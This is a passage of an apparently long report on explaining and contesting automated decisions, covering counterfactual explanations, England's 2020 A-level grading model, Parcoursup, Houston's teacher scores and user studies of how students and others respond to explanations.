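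The applicant can't tell which decision is wrong. Suppose the bank requires a 50 per cent chance of repayment, her true chance is 20 per cent, and that of a very similar applicant is 26 per cent. A bad model might estimate 40 per cent for her and 52 per cent for the other applicant. Refusing her and accepting the other would look unfair, but the bank should have refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues proved similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a few facts that settle the model's decision for nearly all similar records. Even if a person is right that an explanation makes no sense, she has shown only that the model errs somewhere near her case, as most models do.

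The loan of 1,382 marks is an extreme example. It came from a model that the researchers had let grow without limit and that was right about 68 per cent of the time. Since 70 per cent of the people in the records were good borrowers, a bank that accepted everybody would have been right slightly more often. Still, any sensible reviewer who saw that explanation would want to look at the case again. The explanation would meet the triggering standard but fail the overturn standard, so the conclusion is compatible with Huang and Grote's more hopeful one. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave aside ethical objections such as discrimination, for which a counterfactual about race is itself evidence.

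### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues would give people three other kinds of evidence.

One is disagreement between equally good models. A developer makes many arbitrary choices when training a model, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 accept her. If accepting her is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusing her is correct, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

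chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

She learns from this figure that her result may have depended on the bank's arbitrary choice between models. That is a good reason for somebody to review her case, but it doesn't prove that she would repay. The figure also doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because if refusing her is correct, all 70 models that refused her are right.

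The second kind is proof that the bank used wrong facts. They want people to see the data recorded about them and to have limited "what-if" access, so they can enter other data and see the model's result. If the model accepts an applicant with her correct data, she would meet the overturn standard, because the bank can't uphold the refusal without casting doubt on its own model.

The third is overruling evidence, or facts that the model never took into account. Examples are Yaojun's thalassaemia and the handwritten notes and earlier drafts that a student accused of cheating can show her professor. The argument for admitting such evidence is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with more facts makes no more mistakes on average than one with fewer. But a real bank has no model trained on the new fact, so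 an employee has to judge how much difference it makes.

A published formula would help people with the second and third kinds of evidence, since they could enter their own data and see what the formula leaves out. They couldn't learn from it how many equally good formulas would have given a different result. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. They accept that providing it would cost organisations a good deal, but reply that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

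### What legal experts made of four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts whether typical explanations would let a bank customer contest a refusal. They approached about thirty experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's in-house legal consultant. The researchers also interviewed six experts for about half an hour each.

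The imaginary bank used a black-box model, trained on German credit records from the 1970s, that was right about 81.5 per cent of the time. Every expert judged a global SHAP chart, which ranks features by their average effect across all customers. Each also judged two of these three explanations of a single refusal:

- a local SHAP chart of how each fact had moved the customer's risk from the average of 0.30 to 0.68
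- a table of two counterfactuals from DiCE
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to acceptance

The DiCE table concerned an unemployed customer without a current account who wanted to borrow 1,282 euros for furniture. The customer would have got the loan with an overdrawn account and either a guarantor or at least three dependants. A real customer would probably wonder why an overdraft should help. The LORE rule for acceptance required a "checking_account" value above 0.50, on a scale that no customer would recognise.

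| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could the customer use it to check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| LORE | 4 | No or undecided | Divided |

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. One said customers could use the counterfactuals to "verify that their data are entered correctly". Another couldn't see how counterfactuals would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. These comments fit Huang and Grote's analysis fairly well, although Huang and Grote are more doubtful about using counterfactuals to check data. The experts generally preferred explanations of the individual case to the global chart. Several wanted both,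 and some wanted plain text or reasons why the decision was lawful. Their judgements hardly changed when the model had refused a customer who would have been a good borrower.

Nine experts are too few to represent the profession, and State and colleagues found them through their own professional networks. The researchers acknowledge asking some leading questions, and they told the experts to assume that the bank was honest. Nobody had to find a mistake or write a complaint, so the results are opinions about whether customers could contest a decision. The low marks for the global chart are also weak evidence about mechanism explanations in general, because a ranking of average effects is only a rough summary. The experts might have judged a published formula differently.

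### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful for complaints by letting people choose them. The person would enter a change, see whether the result differed, and repeat this a limited number of times. Behm could have asked about his test score and then about his race, instead of learning that a doctorate would have got him the job. This would also leave the organisation less room for explanation hacking.

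With the two recording mistakes in the bursary example, the student would need only one question to learn that her record contained a mistake that affected the decision. She could enter her grades and attendance as she knows them, leave the school's rate as it is, and see the system grant her the bursary. Discrimination is harder to find this way. With ten suspect features, 20 questions would cover only about 2 per cent of the 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible suspicions first, or spreading the questions over different kinds of feature, but they don't say which works better.

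Decision-makers have to limit the number of questions because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. If the university's system returned scores, the student could discover all three weights with three questions, changing one input each time. Copying a complex model takes many more questions, but applicants could pool their answers. They could also use the answers to game the model, and Huang and Grote expect already privileged people to be best at this.

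People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows everything about her own life but not which part of it is causing her headache. They suggest publishing a summary of the features that count most on average. This summary is part of a mechanism explanation, so their way of improving outcome explanations depends partly on explaining the system.

Huang and Grote also want caseworkers to help people choose their questions, as Vredenburgh does. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes a tool for such helpers, an interface developed with social counsellors for understanding and contesting the results of a system that detects welfare fraud. *Contestability on the Margins*, which is about public services, recommends more money for the intermediaries who help with appeals. It also suggests that a system should ask for more information when a case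 is borderline, which could prevent some wrong refusals. Caseworkers would probably be the most expensive part of Huang and Grote's proposal, which leaves open how much cost is acceptable.

### A trial of what-if questions

Huang and Grote argue from examples and don't test their proposal. A trial could borrow from *GAM Coach* (2023), in which 41 American crowdworkers used an interactive tool with data from the lending website LendingClub. Participants looked for changes that would get a loan approved, so the study was about recourse. To study contestability, researchers would have to give people refusals that contain a known error and see who finds it.

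The researchers could put a false entry in some applications, make the model penalise a combination of sex and age in others, and include a few applicants with unusual circumstances. They would leave the remaining refusals correct. Each participant would then receive one kind of help, chosen at random:

- a single counterfactual
- the record, with a request to check it
- a list of the model's inputs and their average importance
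- ten what-if questions
- ten what-if questions and an adviser

Reviewers who didn't know which kind of help a participant had received would judge whether her evidence was enough to trigger a review and whether it was enough to reverse the decision. They would also count challenges to correct refusals, since what-if questions might otherwise seem to work merely because they encouraged people to challenge every refusal. To have a good chance of telling a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 100 participants with wrong refusals in each group.

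The results should be reported separately for each type of mistake. Checking the record will probably work best for false entries, and it requires very few resources. To be worthwhile, what-if questions would have to help with the discriminatory refusals and the unusual applicants, where people can't find the problem by reading their own data. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of the benefit comes from the adviser.

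## Grading and admissions: what was explained and what followed

Education authorities have had to explain disputed automated decisions to large numbers of people, and official reports and court judgments record what those people could do with the explanations. In August 2020, England's exam boards issued more than 700,000 A-level grades, which universities use to choose students. A statistical model designed by the exam regulator, Ofqual, had helped set most of these grades, and Ofqual withdrew the results four days later.

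### How the model set a grade

The government had cancelled the summer exams in March because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would probably have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. It wanted the rankings because people are better at judging which of two students is stronger than at predicting a grade. Teachers also tended to be generous, and almost all of those Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Ofqual explained in its executive summary that if the boards had awarded the teachers' grades, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year.

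Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation in nine steps, using a school with 35 students in one subject. For grade B, it goes like this:

1. Take the school's results from the previous three years. Of 89 earlier students, 38 got a B or better, which is 42.7 per cent.
2. Work out from national data how students with different GCSE results (from exams at 16) usually do in this A-level.
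3. Use the national pattern to predict how many of the school's earlier students would get a B or better. The answer is 38.3 per cent.
4. Do the same for the 2020 students. They had better GCSE results, so the answer is 43.7 per cent.
5. Find the share of students whose GCSE results are on record, in each of the two groups, and take the lower figure, 0.89.
6. Adjust the school's record for the stronger year group: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 per cent.
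7. Go down the teachers' ranking and hand out the grades. Since 47.5 per cent of 35 is 16.6, the top 17 students get a B or better.
8. Give every student a notional mark that shows how close she is to the next grade.
9. Move the grade boundaries for the whole country until the national results match the national prediction.

In this school, the students ranked 18th to 28th got a C at step 7, and the student in 35th place failed. She would have failed even if her teacher had expected all 35 to pass, because 4 of the 89 earlier students had failed. The calculation did not use the teacher's estimated grades. A student's own GCSE results affected her grade only slightly, as part of the prediction for the whole group.

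Ofqual made an exception for small classes because past results can't reliably predict the grades of a handful of students. It measured the size of a class with an average that gives a low figure if either the current or the earlier group is small:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ students this year + 0.5 ÷ students in earlier years)

When a subject group's size was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. When it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model and the ranking. Between these limits, it combined the teachers' grades with the model's results. Ofqual measured size as the harmonic mean of the student numbers for that year and for earlier years. A group with 8 students that year and 24 in earlier years therefore had a size of 12, and its teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ 10, or 30 per cent.

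Because teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes did better. The share of A* grades in Latin was 19.2 percentage points higher than Ofqual had predicted, while the difference in mathematics was 0.2 points. Private schools often have small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

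Across all subjects, 39.1 per cent of A-level grades, about 281,000, were lower than the teacher's estimate. Most of these were lower by one grade, but 3.3 per cent of all grades fell by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. The model raised only 2.2 per cent.

### What a student could find out

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that the detailed account of the method came out on results day, 13 August. The day before, Ofqual had told the public in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, either alone or combined with statistics. This was true, since teachers' rankings of their students are judgements, but a student in a class of 35 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the grade her teacher gave her had counted.

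According to the UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the exam regulators waited so long to publish the method because they had little time, did not want to make students anxious, and worried that schools would change their estimates if they knew it. The last reason applied only until schools submitted their estimates in early June. Ofqual could have published the method then without influencing the estimates, and people would have had two months to find its weaknesses.

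Suppose a student in Ofqual's example school was ranked 18th, her teacher had estimated a B, and she received a C. She could learn from the published method that her teacher's B had not counted, though it would have in a very small class. She could object to both rules, and so could every other student in the country. But she couldn't work out her grade without her rank, her school's past results and the GCSE results of both groups.

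An explanation of her own grade would start with her rank. She could truthfully be told that she would have got a B at step 7 if her teacher had placed her 17th, or if 41 of the 89 earlier students had achieved a B or better, instead of 38. With 41, the prediction would have been 50.9 per cent, enough for 18 students. The statement about her rank might lead her to discover that somebody had entered it wrongly. The one about earlier students, like the bursary student's school letter, would show her that other people's results had counted against her. Neither would explain why her teacher thought 17 classmates were stronger, because the teacher made that judgement outside the model.

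Schools did not have to reveal ranks or estimated grades before results day. They could do so afterwards, and the UK government's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) encouraged them to help students understand how their final grades were determined. Students could not appeal to the exam board themselves. FE Week's *Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels* (2020) reports that they could ask their school to check for an administrative error, and that the school could then appeal. A school could also argue that its earlier students were too different from the current ones. So a student could act on an explanation that revealed an error in her rank, but she had no grounds for appeal if she simply disagreed with it.

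It was also unclear whether she had a right to an explanation under the GDPR. In a statement published by Computer Weekly, the ICO passed on Ofqual's view that no automated decision-making had taken place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, pointed out that this seemed to conflict with Ofqual's own privacy assessment. For students in large classes, Ofqual's argument depended on counting teachers' rankings as human involvement in the decision, even though no teacher decided how many Bs the school would receive.

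### Why Ofqual gave up the grades

On 17 August the UK government announced that students would receive their teachers' grades after all. Ministers blamed "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" in the announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*.

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave MPs a different account in September. His *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* argues that the approach lost public confidence even where it worked exactly as Ofqual had intended. In an earlier consultation, 89 per cent of respondents had supported its aims. People changed their minds when the model gave them or their children a lower grade without an exam to prove themselves in. Taylor thought that neither a better algorithm nor, probably, better communication would have made much difference.

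He also said that Ofqual had known about two problems in advance. The first was that small classes had an advantage. Ofqual had found no solution to this, although he maintained that standardising the grades had reduced private schools' advantage overall. The second problem concerned strong students at schools with weak past results, who received about 0.2 per cent of grades. Ofqual couldn't tell beforehand which of these grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals to correct them.

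Taylor had a reason to call the task impossible, since Ofqual was responsible for carrying it out. However, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that all four UK nations had used somewhat different models and had all lost the public's confidence. But it also thought that regulators should have discussed the models' limits more openly, invited more outside statisticians to test them, and checked individual results far from the teacher's estimate before releasing them.

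An outcome explanation could have exposed wrong entries. The published method let people see what was wrong with the rules, but only after the rules had produced the grades. Most of the complaints Taylor describes were about justification, such as the bursary student's objection to being judged by her school's record.

### France publishes one algorithm and keeps others secret

French students apply to university through a national platform called Parcoursup. Each programme ranks its applicants, and the platform uses the rankings to send out offers. The government published the source code for this national stage in 2018. But an applicant could read the code without learning why a law faculty had ranked her below 900 others, because the faculty made that ranking itself, sometimes with its own sorting program.

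The student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for its local sorting procedures and their source code. The university did not reply, and a local court ruled against the union. In January 2020 the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, sent the dispute to the Constitutional Council.

French administrative law normally gives people a good deal of information about such programs. Under the decree of 2017 that Edwards and Veale described, a public body that has used an algorithm to reach a decision about someone must tell her, if she asks:

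- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to her situation
- the operations it carried out

The university would have to explain the refused bursary by showing the calculation with the student's own figures, disclosing that the decision was based only on the score, and naming the source of the school's completion rate.

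University applicants did not have this right. To protect the secrecy of the selection committees' discussions, the law on Parcoursup treated the general duty as fulfilled if universities told applicants they could request the criteria, the methods and the educational reasons for the decision.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld this exception on the condition that each institution publish a report after the admissions round. A refused applicant can find out how the university ordered and weighted its general criteria and why it rejected her. This information "can contain" the criteria that a local algorithm used. The public can't request these details, so the report must state which criteria the institution used and how far it relied on an algorithm, without identifying applicants, but nobody has to publish the source code.

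On the same day, UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced the end of secrecy, while the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup* (2020) celebrated a decision that confirmed the system. Each reflected only part of the ruling, which gave the union a public account of the criteria but let the ministry keep the exception for applicants.

The ministry later told a member of parliament, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that it would help programmes write the reports, and that it already offered guidance documents and training for this. Applicants had no estimate of their chances, a problem raised in a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale and only partly solved by such reports. They see the expected knowledge and skills, and the general criteria, before they apply. But they learn how a committee actually used its criteria only after it has finished, so the report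 mainly helps the following year's applicants, provided the criteria stay the same.

### Houston's teachers and a score that nobody could check

The Constitutional Council also held that applicants did not need the documents about the algorithm to challenge a refusal effectively in court. Three years earlier, an American judge had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a case about schoolteachers.

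The school district in Houston, Texas, bought scores from a company called SAS, whose secret software compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. A teacher whose score fell below −2 got the lowest rating. The district wanted no more than 15 per cent of teachers with ineffective ratings to stay. A union and nine teachers sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records how little anyone could verify:

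- The district did not check the scores, and SAS would not show it the software.
- Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report and a list of the students linked to them. The district admitted that they could not recalculate their scores from this.
- The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he had seen much more of the code than any teacher could.
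- The district would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's score.

The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court had decided that a description of the laboratory's usual methods was no substitute for a chance to have the samples retested. He held that the teachers likewise needed an opportunity to test their scores. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets, but he wrote that a public body should give up the policy if it can't give its employees a fair hearing while using a secret algorithm.

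A counterfactual would have been easy to provide. A teacher who scored −2.01 would have avoided the lowest rating with −1.99. But she wanted to know whether −2.01 was correct, and she couldn't check that without the formula and other people's data as well as her own. A student in England who disputed her rank would have had a similar difficulty, since she could move up only if a classmate moved down.

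The French and American rulings differ partly because people used the scores differently. French law forbids universities to decide on an algorithm's output alone, and a committee has to assess each application. In Houston, the judge did not believe that an official at a dismissal hearing could freely ignore a score that the district used to define ineffective teachers. Most of the teachers also had contracts that gave them a constitutionally protected claim to their jobs, whereas university applicants have no such claim to a place.

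The teachers won only on this point. The judge rejected their argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be lawful, since the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected their complaint that the rules were too vague. His ruling let the remaining claim go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. Ravitch (2017) reproduces the union's announcement that the district would not dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standard. The teachers never got an explanation of their scores, but the demand for one they could check was enough to make the district stop using the scores.

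### Different decisions about the same student

Jisc, which provides the computer network for British universities and colleges, argued that the right explanation depends on what a system is for. Jisc's *Explaining AI algorithms* (2018) distinguishes four uses:

| Use | What people need to know, according to Jisc |
|---|---|
| Awarding bursaries | Regulators need to know in advance that decisions will be fair, which probably requires a model with parameters that people can understand |
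| Recommending a course | The student needs to know which of her characteristics counted most, and a tool such as LIME can estimate this |
| Predicting performance | The student and her teachers need to know how to improve it, which takes information from the system and knowledge of the student |
| Choosing who sees an advert | The university needs to know only whether the adverts achieve the planned results |

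Jisc's scheme is useful because it stops people from treating "education" as a single case. A student can ignore an odd course recommendation, so a rough account of her own result may be enough. A student who is refused a bursary can't ignore the decision, and she needs more than the scheme gives her, because a regulator that approved the formula in advance wouldn't find a clerk's mistake in her grade average. The scheme's requirements for adverts also seem too weak. A program could fill an engineering course by showing the adverts almost only to boys, and the university would need outcome assessment to notice.

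### A grade is also feedback

Students, unlike most people refused a loan, expect to learn from the decision, which favours explaining the individual result. The BBC's *Exam result details now obtainable for free under GDPR* reported that students in Britain can request the marks and examiners' comments behind a grade free of charge. According to Pinsent Masons, the data protection regulator thought even before the GDPR that a breakdown of marks could help a student decide whether to resit an exam, whether or not it changed her grade. The model used to set A-level grades in 2020 did not take students' work as input, so even the most detailed explanation of a grade could not have given them feedback on their chemistry or history.

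Programs that mark written answers do assess the student's own work. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, distinguish tests used to make decisions about a student from exercises meant to help her learn. After a test, she needs to trace how the program reached her mark, so that somebody can correct mistakes. After an exercise, she needs to see how her answer differs from a good one. They don't think a language model's written justification meets either need, because it may not reflect how the model reached the mark.

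Their own system, AnalyticScore, marks answers of one to five sentences. One question asks what pandas and koalas have in common and how both differ from pythons. The system works in three stages:

1. A language model reads many students' answers and extracts up to 15 statements that an answer might contain.
2. For each statement, a language model gives a new answer 2 if it contains the statement, 1 if it contains part of it, and 0 if it doesn't.
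3. A simple formula adds up a weight for each of these labels and compares the total with the thresholds for each mark.

A student can see which statements the system found in her answer. If it missed one, a teacher can correct the label and recalculate the mark. On ten questions, the system's agreement with human markers was within 0.06 of the most accurate black-box method's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The explanation doesn't cover why the language model chose a particular label, but the student can check the label by rereading her answer. She couldn't check a mark for a long essay's originality this way, and Kim and colleagues tested only short answers.

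In this system, feedback for one student reveals part of the marking scheme to everyone. If the statements and weights become known, teachers can teach them, and students can memorise a sentence about koalas' diets without understanding it. Teaching to the scheme does no harm if it rewards exactly what students should learn, since a pupil who practises long division for the test still learns it. The harm arises when the program relies on something that merely tends to accompany good work, such as long sentences. Schools could reduce the problem by releasing the scheme after the test and not reusing the question, much as French universities publish their criteria after admissions. Some secrecy before a test is therefore easier to defend than secrecy afterwards.

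### Children, parents and teachers

School pupils may be too young to use an explanation written for a bank customer. The GDPR requires clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child", and one of its recitals advises against making solely automated decisions about children. Parents can't always get the information for them. Pinsent Masons reported that, under the older British rules, parents could see a child's educational records only if the child agreed or was unable to act for herself.

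Teachers often have to pass the explanation on, and they may not be neutral. In 2020, schools had to explain grades that depended partly on their own rankings of students. A teacher could truthfully tell a student, "The algorithm lowered your grade," without mentioning that she had ranked the student 18th.

Teachers also have to interpret predictions. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, invented a system that warns teachers which students will fail a physics exam and worked out how it might perform on 1,000 students:

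| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| System predicted a fail | 30 | 50 |
| System predicted a pass | 20 | 900 |

The system predicts the result correctly for 930 of the 1,000 students, or 93 per cent. But only 30 of the 80 students it predicts will fail actually do, or 37.5 per cent. A teacher who knew only the accuracy figure might tell a student that she was almost certain to fail, when most students with that prediction pass. Kieser and colleagues want systems to report the uncertainty of each student's prediction, because the 37.5 per cent is an average across all 80.

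An explanation of the individual prediction would also help the teacher, because she could compare the system's reason with what she knows about the pupil. If the system flagged a girl because she had stopped handing in homework, the teacher might know that the girl had been ill and was now catching up. Without a reason, the teacher could only pass on the warning or ignore it. She would also have to watch the pupils it had not flagged, since the system missed 20 of the 50 who failed.

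## What students and other users make of explanations

England's A-level students all had access to the same published method, and Houston's teachers all received the same general description, so their cases can't show whether a different explanation would have served them better. Testing that requires giving different explanations to similar people and comparing the results. Several researchers have done this, mostly with students. They have usually measured whether people trusted a system or thought it fair, and seldom whether anyone noticed a mistake.

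### Three ways to report a peer grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) started from an incident in a university class. Some students complained that their teaching assistant marked more harshly than the others. The instructor promised to correct the marks statistically, which calmed the students, but they were upset again when they saw the original and corrected marks side by side.

He tested whether this would happen in an online course where students marked each other's essays. A program combined the marks for each essay and corrected them for harsh, generous or unreliable markers. It then showed 103 students their grades in one of three ways, chosen at random:

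- 39 students read only that this was the grade "you received from your peers". That was misleading, because the program had adjusted their grades too.
- 34 students read that their grade was "adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading", using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades".
- 30 students read the same account of the procedure and also saw each marker's original mark and how the program had adjusted it.

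The students had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if their own grade was more than 2 points higher than the one their peers gave them. He measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6 by averaging each student's answers to four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers.

| What the student saw | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
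|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than those who were not. There was no such gap among students who also read about the procedure, but there was among those who read about the procedure and saw the marks.

The account of the procedure was a mechanism explanation, though nobody could have recalculated a grade from it. The marks added an outcome explanation. No group saw the marks without the procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how an outcome explanation works alone. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail may have confused people, who reported understanding the system less well than those who read only about the procedure. It may also have drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade. The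 groups were small, and each average in the table comes from only part of a group.

Some students may have had good reason to lose trust. In an earlier online course that Kizilcec cites, about a third of the median peer grades differed from the instructor's by more than 10 per cent. A student who sees that one marker gave her essay 5 and another gave it 9 learns something about how uncertain her grade is.

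### Describing the grader

In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested two kinds of information about a program that scores essays: a general written explanation, designed after asking students what they needed, and a statement of the program's accuracy. Neither affected students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially how far it differed from the one students had expected. Disappointment therefore mattered here as it did in the online course, but explaining how the program worked didn't make up for it.

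*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial with 155 students on an introductory computing course in the United States. The students described in plain English what short pieces of code did. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 marked their answers and suggested improvements, so every student received some feedback on their own work.

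The 81 students in the treatment group also read that the grader's developers had used earlier students' answers, that it graded answers by their overall meaning rather than by keywords, and that it was about as accurate as a human marker. They took a short quiz on these points. Each question then came with the number of earlier answers the researchers had tested the grader on and the share it had marked correctly. This information combined a partial mechanism explanation with some outcome assessment.

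These students agreed more strongly than the other 74 that the grading was accurate (0.90 against 0.59, on a scale from −2 to 2). They were no more willing to let the grader mark their exams (0.78 against 0.84, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

The gain in perceived accuracy is weak evidence that the students understood the grader better, because the researchers had just told them it was accurate. It was also the only one of nine survey comparisons that was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the information had no effect and the nine answers were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one significant result.

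By briefly describing how the grader works, the information could also correct students' mistaken beliefs about it, a purpose that a trust survey could easily miss. Orgill and colleagues cite earlier research in which students wrote worse answers because they wrongly believed that such graders only look for keywords. But the information offered little to a student whose correct answer the grader had rejected, beyond advice to reword it and, if that didn't work, to change it more substantially. Similar shares of the two groups complained that the grader was too strict (26 per cent with the information, 30 per cent without). Students on the course could already ask staff to correct a mark, which may be why both groups were fairly willing to accept the grader in exams.

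*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented to the American Educational Research Association in April 2026, reports that learners trusted a language model's essay scores more after the researchers disclosed how SHAP works. The disclosure covered the method used to explain a score, not how the language model scored the essay. Trust was highest among learners with middling ability in computational thinking, rather than among the most able, who were best equipped to judge such a system.

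### Advice that students can use

Outcome explanations have a clearer purpose when a system predicts a student's performance while she still has time to improve. Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, includes four user studies. In one, 114 university students judged explanations given as feedback halfway through a semester. The participants in the other three were professors, teachers and experts in learning.

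The student study used a system described in *iLLuMinaTE* (2024). The system takes the output of a tool such as LIME and has a language model work out the causal connections, choose what to mention and write an explanation for the student. The students preferred these explanations to the ones taken directly from LIME, a variant of LIME, and CEM. They could also use them to identify actions that might improve their performance.

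That result is encouraging for recourse, but nobody followed the students to see whether the actions worked, and *iLLuMinaTE* leaves long-term effects to future research. The preference also doesn't show that the texts described the model accurately. Explanation tools often disagree about the same student, and a student who reads one well-written paragraph can't tell from it that another tool would have given a different explanation.

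### Refusals that seem fair

Most people who get a loan or insurance decision have no teacher to help them interpret it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or whose bank account it had frozen. They compared four styles of explanation:

- Input influence lists the inputs and how much each counted for or against the person.
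- Sensitivity states what would have had to be different, as a counterfactual does.
- A case-based explanation describes the most similar past customer and what happened to that customer.
- A demographic explanation gives the results for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

The first three styles are outcome explanations, while the demographic style is closer to outcome assessment. One participant asked what anybody could do with the demographic information that 1.5 per cent of women had had their accounts frozen. None of the four styles describes the whole system.

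In one online experiment, 325 people read 12 cases each and rated whether the process was fair, the factors appropriate and the result deserved. Each person saw either one style of explanation throughout or none. Style made little difference, except in ratings of the loan process's fairness and one set of ratings of the factors. There were clear differences in another experiment, where 65 people compared all four styles, presented as coming from four lenders or insurers that had turned down the same customer. People judged decisions less fair when the explanation was case-based than when it showed what would have changed the result.

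Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see the same style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case. A real applicant usually receives only one letter, so the first experiment is probably closer to her situation, unless she applies to several lenders.

They also interviewed 19 people who were working through the cases. One thought it was right to refuse a man a loan as long as the lender told him what would have got it approved. Others objected to judging somebody by what a similar customer had done. The applicant is refused in both situations, and the participants had no evidence that the lender had recorded his income correctly. A counterfactual explanation, like the one the first participant accepted, can make a refusal look reasonable whether or not it is. The case-based explanation annoyed people partly because it showed that the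 system generalises from other customers, which is how most predictive models work.

### Explaining the rules, then the result

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave people both kinds of explanation about a small but real decision. In 23 groups, 71 people used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks they could take home. Each person distributed points among the items to show what they wanted. The algorithm looked for the division that made the product of everyone's point totals as large as possible. A division worth 60 points to one person and 50 to another (product 3,000) therefore beats one worth 50 to each (product 2,500), although the second is more equal.

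People rated the fairness of their own share from 1 to 7 after seeing the result. They then read a step-by-step account of the rules, saw a table of everyone's points and items, and rated their share again. They rated it a third time after they had a chance to change the division, first alone and then in discussion with their group.

| First opinion of their own share | First rating | After both explanations | After a chance to change it |
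|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Less fair (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |

The two groups' ratings moved closer together after the explanations. Across all 71 people, the average rating fell slightly, from 5.38 to about 5.19. Some of the narrowing would probably have happened anyway, since people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing an explanation.

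The second rating came after both explanations, so only the interviews can separate their effects. People said the rules alone hadn't made them trust the algorithm or see the result as fair. The table had more influence, both positive and negative. Some people discovered that nobody else had wanted the items they got, and others that their neighbours had done much better. Eight people realised they disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness. One of them had no objection to the rule until he saw how unevenly it had treated his own group, which suggests that people sometimes need to see the result to judge the mechanism.

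Fairness ratings rose most after people had a chance to change the division, although only about a fifth of the groups changed it. In the grading trial, too, there were students who accepted a computer grader when they could appeal to staff. People may care more about being able to object than about either kind of explanation.

The table also discouraged some objections. Twelve people blamed a disappointing result on whoever had entered the points, not on the algorithm. Seven found it hard to say they were unhappy because, judging by the numbers, they ought to have been satisfied. One woman hadn't got what she wanted, but everybody could see she had got her second choice. An accurate list of figures could discourage a customer from objecting to a loan decision in the same way, even if it left out something important about her.

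### Why the studies disagree

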